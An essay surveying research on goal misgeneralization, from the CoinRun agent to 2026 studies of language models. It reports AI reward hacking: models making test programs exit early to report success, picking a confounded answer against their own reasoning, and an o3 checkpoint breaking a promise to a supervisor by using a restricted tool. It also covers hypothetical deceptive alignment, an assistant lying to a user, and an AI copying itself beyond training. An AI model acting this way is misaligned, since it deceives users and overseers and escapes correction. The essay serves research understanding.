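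Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, makes much of this difference, although he is very pessimistic about future AI. Pretraining, he points out, turns observations directly into behavior: a model that sees the letter "a" come next in some context becomes more likely to write "a" there itself. Later training then mostly selects among habits that the model picked up from people. He illustrates this with made-up numbers for a difficult mathematical proof. A random network might produce the proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰, a pretrained model with probability 0.1%, and a fully trained model with probability 30%. Counted in doublings of the probability, pretraining supplies about 156 out of 164, or 95%. (Byrnes says 99%, but he is guessing either way.)

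If that is roughly right, a language model has a very different inductive bias from a CoinRun agent. Running right was an easy solution for a network trained from scratch, but for a model that starts with human habits, the easiest solution may be to do what a person would have done. Developers can also shape the bias deliberately. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, a 2026 paper, models that had trained on documents describing their intended values followed those values 90% of the time after further, ambiguous training. The method worked less well for behavior that the training data described without giving examples.

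But a model can understand a goal without adopting it, as Ngo, Chan and Mindermann point out in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2024). Understanding human concepts also increases the number of goals a model could learn by mistake. A CoinRun agent could hardly learn to seek its programmers' approval, because it has no concept of them. A language model could learn to convince whoever grades its answers, which would earn the same reward as telling the truth whenever the grader knows the truth.

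Human grading also makes failures harder to classify. Everybody agrees that CoinRun's reward was correct, but the human ratings OpenAI used to train its language model InstructGPT may not have been. The model gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Raters had been told to put helpfulness before harmlessness, and when Shah and colleagues asked one of the model's developers about such answers, the developer guessed that their ratings had been quite noisy. The failure was goal misgeneralization if the raters would have preferred a polite refusal, and specification gaming if they would have preferred the advice. Shah's team expects such cases to become harder to settle as systems grow more complicated.

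### Noticing that the goal is unclear

A forum comment on the CoinRun experiment by Armstrong's team gives a different reason for optimism. The commenter argues that AI becomes extremely dangerous at about the point where it can do science reliably and so improve itself. Doing science requires noticing when two hypotheses fit all the data and finding a way to test them. The first time such a system met a coin away from the wall, it would notice that "get the coin" and "go to the far right" both fit its experience, give them roughly equal odds, and then try each one or ask a human. A system that can't do this would be poor at science and therefore less dangerous, unless it is superhumanly persuasive or somebody lets it control weapons.

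This seems right if the system is still trying to find out what people want and treats past reward as evidence about it. But if training has already given an agent the goal of reaching the wall, a coin in an odd place gives it no reason to question that goal, even if it understands that its designers wanted the coin.

Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant of this kind that schedules Alice's social life. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, she likes to meet friends in restaurants, and the assistant learns to book restaurants rather than to arrange whatever she prefers. When the pandemic arrives, she asks for a video call. The assistant already knows that she wants one, so asking her would not help. To get her to a restaurant anyway, it reminds her how much she has missed the curry at Thai Noodle, then tells her falsely that vaccinated people can't catch COVID.

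The other example is a deceptive system that behaves well only so that nobody shuts it down. Even a correct reward function would give it the same reward as a system that does its task as intended. If its designers hoped to see it ask whether they meant the coin or the wall, it could do that too.

Both examples assume the undesired goal. They show that being good at science does not rule out a misgeneralized goal, but not that training would produce one in such a system. The closest toy example is the 3D agent that kept following its partner while it could see its penalties adding up, and that agent had never needed to learn from such penalties.

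A model's knowledge may also make the problem easier to detect. A CoinRun agent knows nothing about its designers' wishes, so its network contains no such knowledge to find, but a deceptive system has to know that its behavior is unwelcome. Shah and colleagues suggest looking for that knowledge with interpretability tools or using other models to expose it, though they warn that a system might learn to evade these methods too. They also discuss keeping several models that all fit the training data and deferring to humans when the models disagree. This would build in the caution that the forum commenter expects to arise naturally, but a system that could act only when all the models agreed might rarely act.

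### Generality

In the forum thread *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?*, one reader concluded that systems can misgeneralize competently in weird circumstances, but don't do so by default in most situations. Rohin Shah agreed that this was true of systems in 2022, because they were not very general or competent. He did not expect it to stay true as systems became more general and competent.

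Ngo and colleagues describe one way this could happen. An agent might learn to predict where each plan will lead and, separately, to score the predicted outcomes. Better predictions make the agent less likely to blunder in a new situation. But if the scores are wrong, better predictions also make it more effective at reaching the wrong outcome. The same improvement can therefore reduce capability misgeneralization and make goal misgeneralization worse.

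Goal misgeneralization can make up a larger share of failures without becoming more common. Suppose a narrow agent fails in 40 out of 100 new situations and stays competent in 4 of those failures, while a more general agent fails in only 5 and stays competent in 4. The share of failures that are competent rises from a tenth to four fifths, but their number stays the same. Broader training also tends to break up confounds, which could reduce that number. Shah's prediction is therefore more plausible for the share of failures that are competent than for their total number.

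The goals of more general systems may also be harder to identify. Shah said that language models in unusual circumstances still looked competent in some respects, but that his team had trouble attributing any simple goal to them. A more skeptical commenter found it awkward to say that a language model has goals at all. If nobody can say what goal a system is pursuing, its failure does not meet the usual definitions of goal misgeneralization, even if the system looks competent.

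### What kind of systems will future AI be?

Byrnes accepts that pretraining on human text is a reason to feel better about today's language models, but he doesn't expect the reassurance to last. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he responds to the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, who predict that powerful agents will learn mainly from their own experience. Byrnes agrees, and thinks such agents will have more in common with MuZero, a game-playing program from 2019, than with language models. If so, the CoinRun agent would be a better model of future AI than today's language models are.

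The failure would work a little differently, though. The CoinRun agents used their critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, only during training, while the agents Byrnes has in mind would use theirs to judge every plan. A critic learns to match the reward in familiar situations, so its estimate may be badly wrong for inventive plans, which are unfamiliar almost by definition.

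Byrnes thinks the clearest examples come from people. Many people refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, and some alcoholics take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. In his account, the brain's reward function would rate the addictive drug as good, but the person's learned estimate rates it as bad, and the person acts on the estimate. This is good for the person, but a programmer might be alarmed to see an agent override the reward function they wrote.

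In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes narrows the claim. An agent that keeps learning as it works will go to the wall, get no reward, and adjust. Goal misgeneralization then matters only when the agent does something irreversible, such as permanently editing its own reward function, or deliberately avoids an experience that would change it, as with the drug. Shah's team argues in the same forum thread that continual learning makes little difference, because an AI might copy itself to a server where no further training takes place. Copying itself would also be irreversible, so the two positions are closer than they sound. The version of Tree Gridworld where the forest never grows back is a better toy model of irreversible action than CoinRun.

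In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes extends the worry to language models. He expects either that a new kind of system based on reinforcement learning and planning will reach artificial superintelligence (ASI), or that developers will modify language models until they use the same methods. A commenter objected that language models already get a growing share of reinforcement learning, which casts doubt on his claim that their abilities come mostly from imitation. The commenter also suggested that a model trained to imitate humans might keep human-like goals as it gets better at pursuing them.

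Byrnes acknowledged that his estimate of the role of imitation could stop being true if reinforcement learning were scaled up enough, and that people should then worry more. The comparison with game-playing agents therefore gets stronger as more of a model's behavior comes from reward and less from human text.

### From a wrong goal to a dangerous one

Ngo and colleagues use the toy experiments as part of an argument about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs at or above human level on a wide range of mental tasks. They cite an agent in Keys and Chests that competently pursued the wrong goal because of an accidental correlation between keys and reward. They acknowledge that training on more tasks would remove many such correlations, but some might remain. For example, many real tasks require resources, so training could keep reinforcing the goal of acquiring them.

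However, an agent that hoards useless keys is not dangerous. The argument that goal misgeneralization could lead to catastrophe requires several more premises, which Ngo and colleagues support with other evidence.

| Premise | Do the toy agents support it? | Other evidence from Ngo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A system can learn a proxy goal from a correct reward | Yes | InstructGPT's answers about crime, as a conjecture |
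| It plans toward a goal that it represents internally | No | Some navigation agents learned internal representations that helped them plan routes |
| Its goal applies broadly and over long periods | No | InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in English, then also followed them in French |
| It knows that it is an AI in training | No | An early GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions on topics such as its architecture and training |
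| It seeks power | No | A theorem finds that optimal policies for random rewards tend to move toward states that are useful for many goals |

This evidence varies in quality. Following instructions in French is a real case of broad generalization, but it provides little evidence about goals that last for years, and it is also what the developers would have wanted. The theorem is about optimal policies, although later work extends it to some suboptimal ones. A model that can answer questions about being an AI may not use that knowledge to decide how to behave.

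If all the premises held, more varied training, the standard remedy, would stop working. A system that understood training and aimed to preserve its goal would behave well in whatever situations its trainers added, so its reward would create no pressure to change the goal. Ngo and colleagues call this deceptive alignment.

### Should toy successes count too?

If a small experiment that goes wrong is evidence about large models, one that goes right should be too. Zack Davis explores this in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), a dialogue between Simplicia, an optimist, and Doomimir, a pessimist. Simplicia's example is a small network trained on some of the sums in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Countless functions fit those sums and get the others wrong, but the network learned to arrange the numbers in a circle and calculate from their positions,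 which gave the right answers to sums it had never seen.

Simplicia finds the CoinRun failure unsurprising given how the agent was trained, and thinks it is easy to fix. Doomimir asks whether she could have predicted it, because someone will have to predict such failures in a sufficiently powerful system.

The arithmetic network is as good an existence proof as CoinRun. It is a counterexample to the claim that training must miss the intended solution because wrong ones vastly outnumber it. But its test was easier, because the new sums were of the same kind as the old ones. That is like testing CoinRun agents on new levels with the coin still at the end, where they also did well. The DeepMind agents that trained with coins only in the last fifth of the level and then collected coins anywhere are a fairer comparison. Their success under distribution shift deserves as much weight as the failure.

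Doomimir also objects that a con man may repay a $5 loan in the hope of getting a larger one. Good behavior is weaker evidence when the system could be faking it. This matters for a system that detects that people are testing it, but not for an arithmetic network, which isn't faking anything.

Jacob Steinhardt (2022), in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, argues that thought experiments can help predict future AI, although they have weaknesses. They lead him to expect failures that no existing system exhibits and that may appear too quickly for anyone to wait and see. But in the same series, *More Is Different for AI*, he also argues that well-chosen experiments on current systems can reveal a lot about later ones. One of his examples is that tiny, deliberate changes to an image can fool a neural network, a problem that researchers discovered in 2013 and that has persisted through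 major changes in how networks are built and trained.

He also points out that biologists studying viruses that infect bacteria made discoveries that held for far more complex organisms. A reader replied that aliens who had studied only *E. coli* might infer that humans reproduce by dividing in two. Both points are fair, and it is hard to know in advance which findings will carry over. CoinRun's general lesson about confounds is more likely to do so than any particular preference, such as the maze agent's preference for color.

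Ajeya Cotra is more doubtful about small experiments. In the *Appendices* to a 2022 essay on the risk of AI takeover, she imagines aliens who learn that a human spaceship will arrive in ten years and experiment on mice to work out how worried to be. She calls the analogy deliberately over-extreme, but takes it more seriously than she thinks most machine-learning researchers do. She mainly worries that a capable model will do whatever earns the most reward, including deceiving the people who grade it. The models of 2022 lacked the creativity and awareness of their situation to do that, so she could not learn much from experiments on them.

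For the same reason, she doubts that more varied training would be enough. She grants that a maze agent that learned to seek yellow things would probably have learned about shape if the colors had varied. But if a model understands that it is in training, more varied tasks won't make it forget that. It will look for whatever strategy now earns the most reward.

Cotra describes results that would change her mind. Researchers would first show that a pretrained model has some capability, such as recognizing red. They would then choose training that should encourage the model to use it, such as a reward for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that the model will instead do some other specific thing, such as approach purple objects. She would want to see this many times, in many domains. She reasons that anyone who expects a powerful model not to pursue reward is claiming to know a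 particular way training falls short, and should be able to say what the model will do instead.

Explaining after the fact why an agent ran past a coin does not meet this standard. Brown and Young's predictions come closer, but they concern only maze agents. Those agents had no pretraining, so they had no prior concept of red to ignore.

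## What happens when the same test is run on language models?

In 2022, the DeepMind group that built the gridworlds tried a version of the test on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher was supposed to work out sums containing unknowns, such as x + y − 3, by asking the user for each unknown value and then giving the answer. The prompt contained ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknowns, which fit "ask for whatever is missing" and "always ask something first" equally well. Gopher handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly, but when a sum had none, it still asked a needless question such as "What's 6?" before answering.

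The Gopher example only loosely resembles CoinRun, because the model picked up the habit from a prompt, with no reward and no change to its parameters. InstructGPT did learn from reward, but its advice on stealing may have been specification gaming. The 2022 work therefore contained no clear case of a language model learning the wrong goal from a correct reward.

### When the answer is always A

Four years later, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran a much closer analogue of CoinRun in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned grade-school math problems into multiple-choice questions with four options. The correct option was always A in the 1,266 training questions but could be any of the four in the 135 test questions. For comparison, they trained other copies of each model on the same training questions with the options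 shuffled.

The experiments used ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The learning algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The models earned reward for choosing the correct option and for using the right format. The reward never counted a wrong answer as correct.

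Many of the models learned to pick A. Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% accuracy to 31%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and chose A 94% of the time. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time. The larger Qwen2.5 models largely didn't learn to pick A and kept their accuracy. Size alone doesn't predict the outcome, since Llama 3.1-8B is bigger than most of the models in the experiment.

One possible reason for the collapse is that the shortcut earned more reward than solving the problems. A model that solves 80% of the problems misses the reward on the other 20%, while a model that always picks A is rewarded every time. The order of training probably widened this gap. The models first had to give a letter with no reasoning, then a letter followed by reasoning, and could reason before choosing only in the last stage. A model that can already solve nearly every problem gains little from the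 shortcut, which would fit the resistance of the larger Qwen2.5 models, although Mishra and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Some of the models that picked A could still do the math. One test question gives the prices of three juice boxes and asks how much more the third costs than the second. A Qwen2.5-3B model trained on questions where the answer was always A correctly calculated $11 − $9 = $2, which was option D, but then chose A, which was 3. The table gives the share of test questions on which a model chose a wrong option even though its reasoning supported the right one, as judged by another language model.

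| Model | Options shuffled in training | Answer always A in training | Always A, then extra training with shuffled options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11% | 43% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 66% | under 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3% | 5% | under 1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2% | 29% | 11% |

A stricter check, which compares the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer, gave a rate of 19% for the Qwen2.5-3B models instead of 66%. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but under both measures it started low and rose steeply.

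These cases matter because accuracy alone can't distinguish a model that has lost its math ability from one that still has it but doesn't use it. They match CoinRun imperfectly, though, because the CoinRun agent needed its skill at jumping and dodging to reach the wall. Picking A takes no skill, so the model keeps its math ability without using it for the new goal, and "shortcut" describes this behavior at least as well as "goal".

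The habit of choosing A also spread beyond math. On 50 questions about subjects such as biology and formal logic, Qwen2.5-1.5B models chose A 72–80% of the time after always-A training, compared with 24–32% after shuffled training. The researchers also asked the models to choose between a career of killing people for money (A) and one of honest work (B). Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 84% of 50 samples, but never did so when the researchers swapped the two options. Without the swap, the 84% result would have looked like evidence that math training had corrupted the model's values. Most of the larger models almost never chose killing in either position.

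Finally, the team trained the always-A models for 200 more steps with the options shuffled. This fixed some of them on math, but not always on other subjects. Two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B models still chose A on about 84% of the questions in other subjects, and on the career question the model still chose killing 70% of the time.

These results come from fairly small models, and the team trained only adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model. They also tested only one confound, with the correct answer at A in every training question. Koch and colleagues moved the coin in 2% of training levels, but nobody has yet checked what happens to these models when the correct answer is somewhere other than A in the same share of training questions.

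### Why old goals can outlast new training

The maze agents that Brown and Young trained also kept old preferences after new training, and the cause is easier to see in their case. When the old and new targets shared a feature, such as a color, the agents' preference for that feature grew stronger, and they learned less about whatever was new.

Brown and Young's predictive model suggests why. In the model's simplest form, an object's value is the sum of the values of its color and shape, and training raises that sum to a fixed level and then stops. Suppose the level is 2 and all values start at 0. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 1 each. A black cross now has a value of 1, so training on it adds only 1 more, split evenly between black and cross. The final values are 1.5 for cross, 1 for red and 0.5 for black. The agent therefore prefers red to black, although its latest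 target was black, because nothing in the second stage lowered the value of red.

The full model, which has 57 fitted parameters shared across 298 agents, did better than versions that used only the last stage of training. But a version that did not use the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the agents' preferences.

The persistence of option A is more surprising than that of red, because extra training with shuffled options does penalize picking A whenever A is wrong, though only on math questions. Brown and Young hope their approach will eventually cover the many training stages of large models.

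### Planting the failure first

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately put a failure into a language model and then studied how further training affected it. They gave Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, multiple-choice questions labeled either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", with identical questions under both labels.

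The team first trained the model to imitate 1,500 transcripts featuring two characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. Each reply begins with the character's name, which makes the model's policy easy to identify. After this stage, the model replied as each character about half the time.

The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning on label A questions only, rewarding correct answers. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to zero under label B. The original Gemma model scored about 0.65 on these questions, so reinforcement learning mostly recovered an ability that the planting had partly hidden. When the team trained on label B instead, the model became Bob.

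Barzdukas and colleagues describe the model as a weighted mixture of policies:

π_w(y | x) = Σᵢ wᵢ πᵢ(y | x), where wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ηⱼ)

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, πᵢ is one of the policies and wᵢ is its weight, which depends on an adjustable number ηᵢ. Let rᵢ be the average reward that policy i earns in training, and R̄ the average for the whole mixture. In this idealized model, reinforcement learning changes ηᵢ at the rate wᵢ(rᵢ − R̄). Policies that earn less than the best one eventually lose all their weight. If two policies tie for best, the one that started with more weight pulls further ahead. The formula doesn't include behavior outside training, so Alice's refusals under label B don't reduce her weight.

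Because the researchers planted both policies, the experiment is no evidence that ordinary training would produce an Alice. It shows only that reinforcement learning can select such a policy if the model already contains it. The mixture also left out the intended policy, which is to answer under both labels. That policy would have tied with Alice in training on label A, and the formula implies that whichever of the two started with more weight would have increased its lead. If pretraining gives the intended policy much more starting weight, as the argument from pretraining suggests, Alice might never have taken over. CoinRun is better evidence about what ordinary training produces, since its agents developed the habit of running right without anyone planting it.

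*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) supports a similar reading. It applies the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the change in a trait to how strongly the trait is associated with reproductive success. In a toy policy trained with GRPO, a trait that the reward ignored became more common when it was correlated with the quality that earned reward, and less common when the correlation was negative. But a trait that appeared in none of the possible actions could not spread, however strong the correlation, and experiments that plant a failure guarantee that the trait is present to be selected.

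The planted failure did not depend on the artificial labels. Barzdukas and colleagues saw the same pattern when they replaced the labels with two different question sets, or made one policy reason in English and the other in Chinese. They also saw it in larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters. In another version, where the tasks carried dates, a model trained on tasks from 2025 underperformed on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on the 2026 tasks fixed the underperformance on those tasks but not on the 2027 ones, so a developer who kept retraining such a model on the latest tasks would still see it underperform on the next year's.

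### Does more varied training still help?

In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels prevented much of the failure. Barzdukas and colleagues built a case where more variety doesn't help in this way. With six labels and a suitable set of planted policies, training on three of the labels taught the model to refuse under the other three.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why traits become more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model in which reward-seeking can win out even if it is very rare at the start, provided that training is diverse enough.

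Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training attempts, split evenly across environments, and each environment has its own trick that earns reward only there. Each trick is useful in 1,000 attempts if there are 10 environments, but in only 10 attempts if there are 1,000. Working out what the grader rewards is useful in all 10,000 attempts either way. Adding environments to discourage a narrow habit like moving right would therefore also make reward-seeking more useful relative to such habits.

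But doing what the user wants is also useful in all 10,000 attempts, as long as the grader is right. So the example explains why general strategies might beat narrow ones, but not why reward-seeking would beat the intended behavior. That would require something more, such as mistakes by the grader or a model that already tended to think about grading.

Varying the training tasks can't easily distinguish a reward-seeking model from a well-intentioned one. When researchers moved the coin in CoinRun, the reward moved with it, so agents that ran to the wall lost out. A grader's verdict can't be separated from the reward this way, because the verdict is the reward. The two models score the same when the grader and the developers agree on a task, and the reward-seeking model scores higher when they disagree.

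In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking by changing what a trained model believes about the grader. They trained two copies of the model, each on a different set of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. The model is reward-seeking to the extent that the two copies' behavior differs in the direction of the grader's supposed preference.

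The shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), uses a coding example to explain why the test contrasts two authorities. A model that reads that graders like a certain style of code might start using it to please the grader. But it might also use the style because it infers that users like it, or simply because it has just read about it. Telling the model that the user or developer wants the opposite helps rule out the other two explanations.

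The team applied the method to versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they said it rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On 14 coding tests, the late versions also sided with the grader more than the early ones did, while their preferences among other authorities changed comparatively little.

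This is the closest equivalent to moving the coin in a frontier model, and the team introduces the work with the CoinRun example. It also shows that the problem can grow with training. That trend may not be general, because *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect and did not find it in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. The method also measures how a model responds to beliefs that researchers have instilled, and the model may behave differently with its own beliefs.

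Developers can also choose what the added variety contains. OpenAI has tried adding a small amount of reinforcement learning data that rewards traits such as honesty and openness to correction in realistic conversations, and reports encouraging evidence. But a reward-seeking model could learn to display those traits whenever it predicted that a grader would look for them, so the contrastive test would be a useful check on the result.

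### Why production failures don't settle it

Language models have misbehaved in more realistic training than the experiments above, but mostly because the reward was wrong. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models in coding environments that Anthropic had used in real training runs and that were open to cheating. The models, which had learned about the possible cheats beforehand, began to use them, for instance by making a test program exit early and report success. They then misbehaved in unrelated situations too.

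Those environments rewarded cheating, so the first step was specification gaming. The later spread of misbehavior resembles goal misgeneralization, because the models carried something they had learned into new situations. But it started from a faulty reward, so it can't directly confirm the toy result. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* has the same limitation. It reports that language models often learned to exploit loopholes in four specially built games, including one in which the model could tamper with its own reward.

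In the production work, telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the spread of misbehavior, even though cheating still earned reward. So models can learn different things from the same reward, depending on what else they see in training, which is also the main lesson of CoinRun.

The o3 results are harder to classify. If the graders in that training run were always right, pleasing the grader was a proxy that earned the same reward as the intended goal, and the broken promises are goal misgeneralization. If the graders sometimes rewarded bad work, training directly rewarded the model for attending to the grader over the user. Højmark and colleagues point out that reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model may skip difficult tests out of habit without considering reward, and a reward-seeking model may behave well because it expects good behavior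 to score well.

To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to check the rewards themselves across a large sample of the tasks that shaped the behavior. This is easy for 1,266 math questions with known answers. For a frontier model, they would have to review judgments of long pieces of work whose quality is disputed, and doing that reliably would take a better grader than the one used in training.
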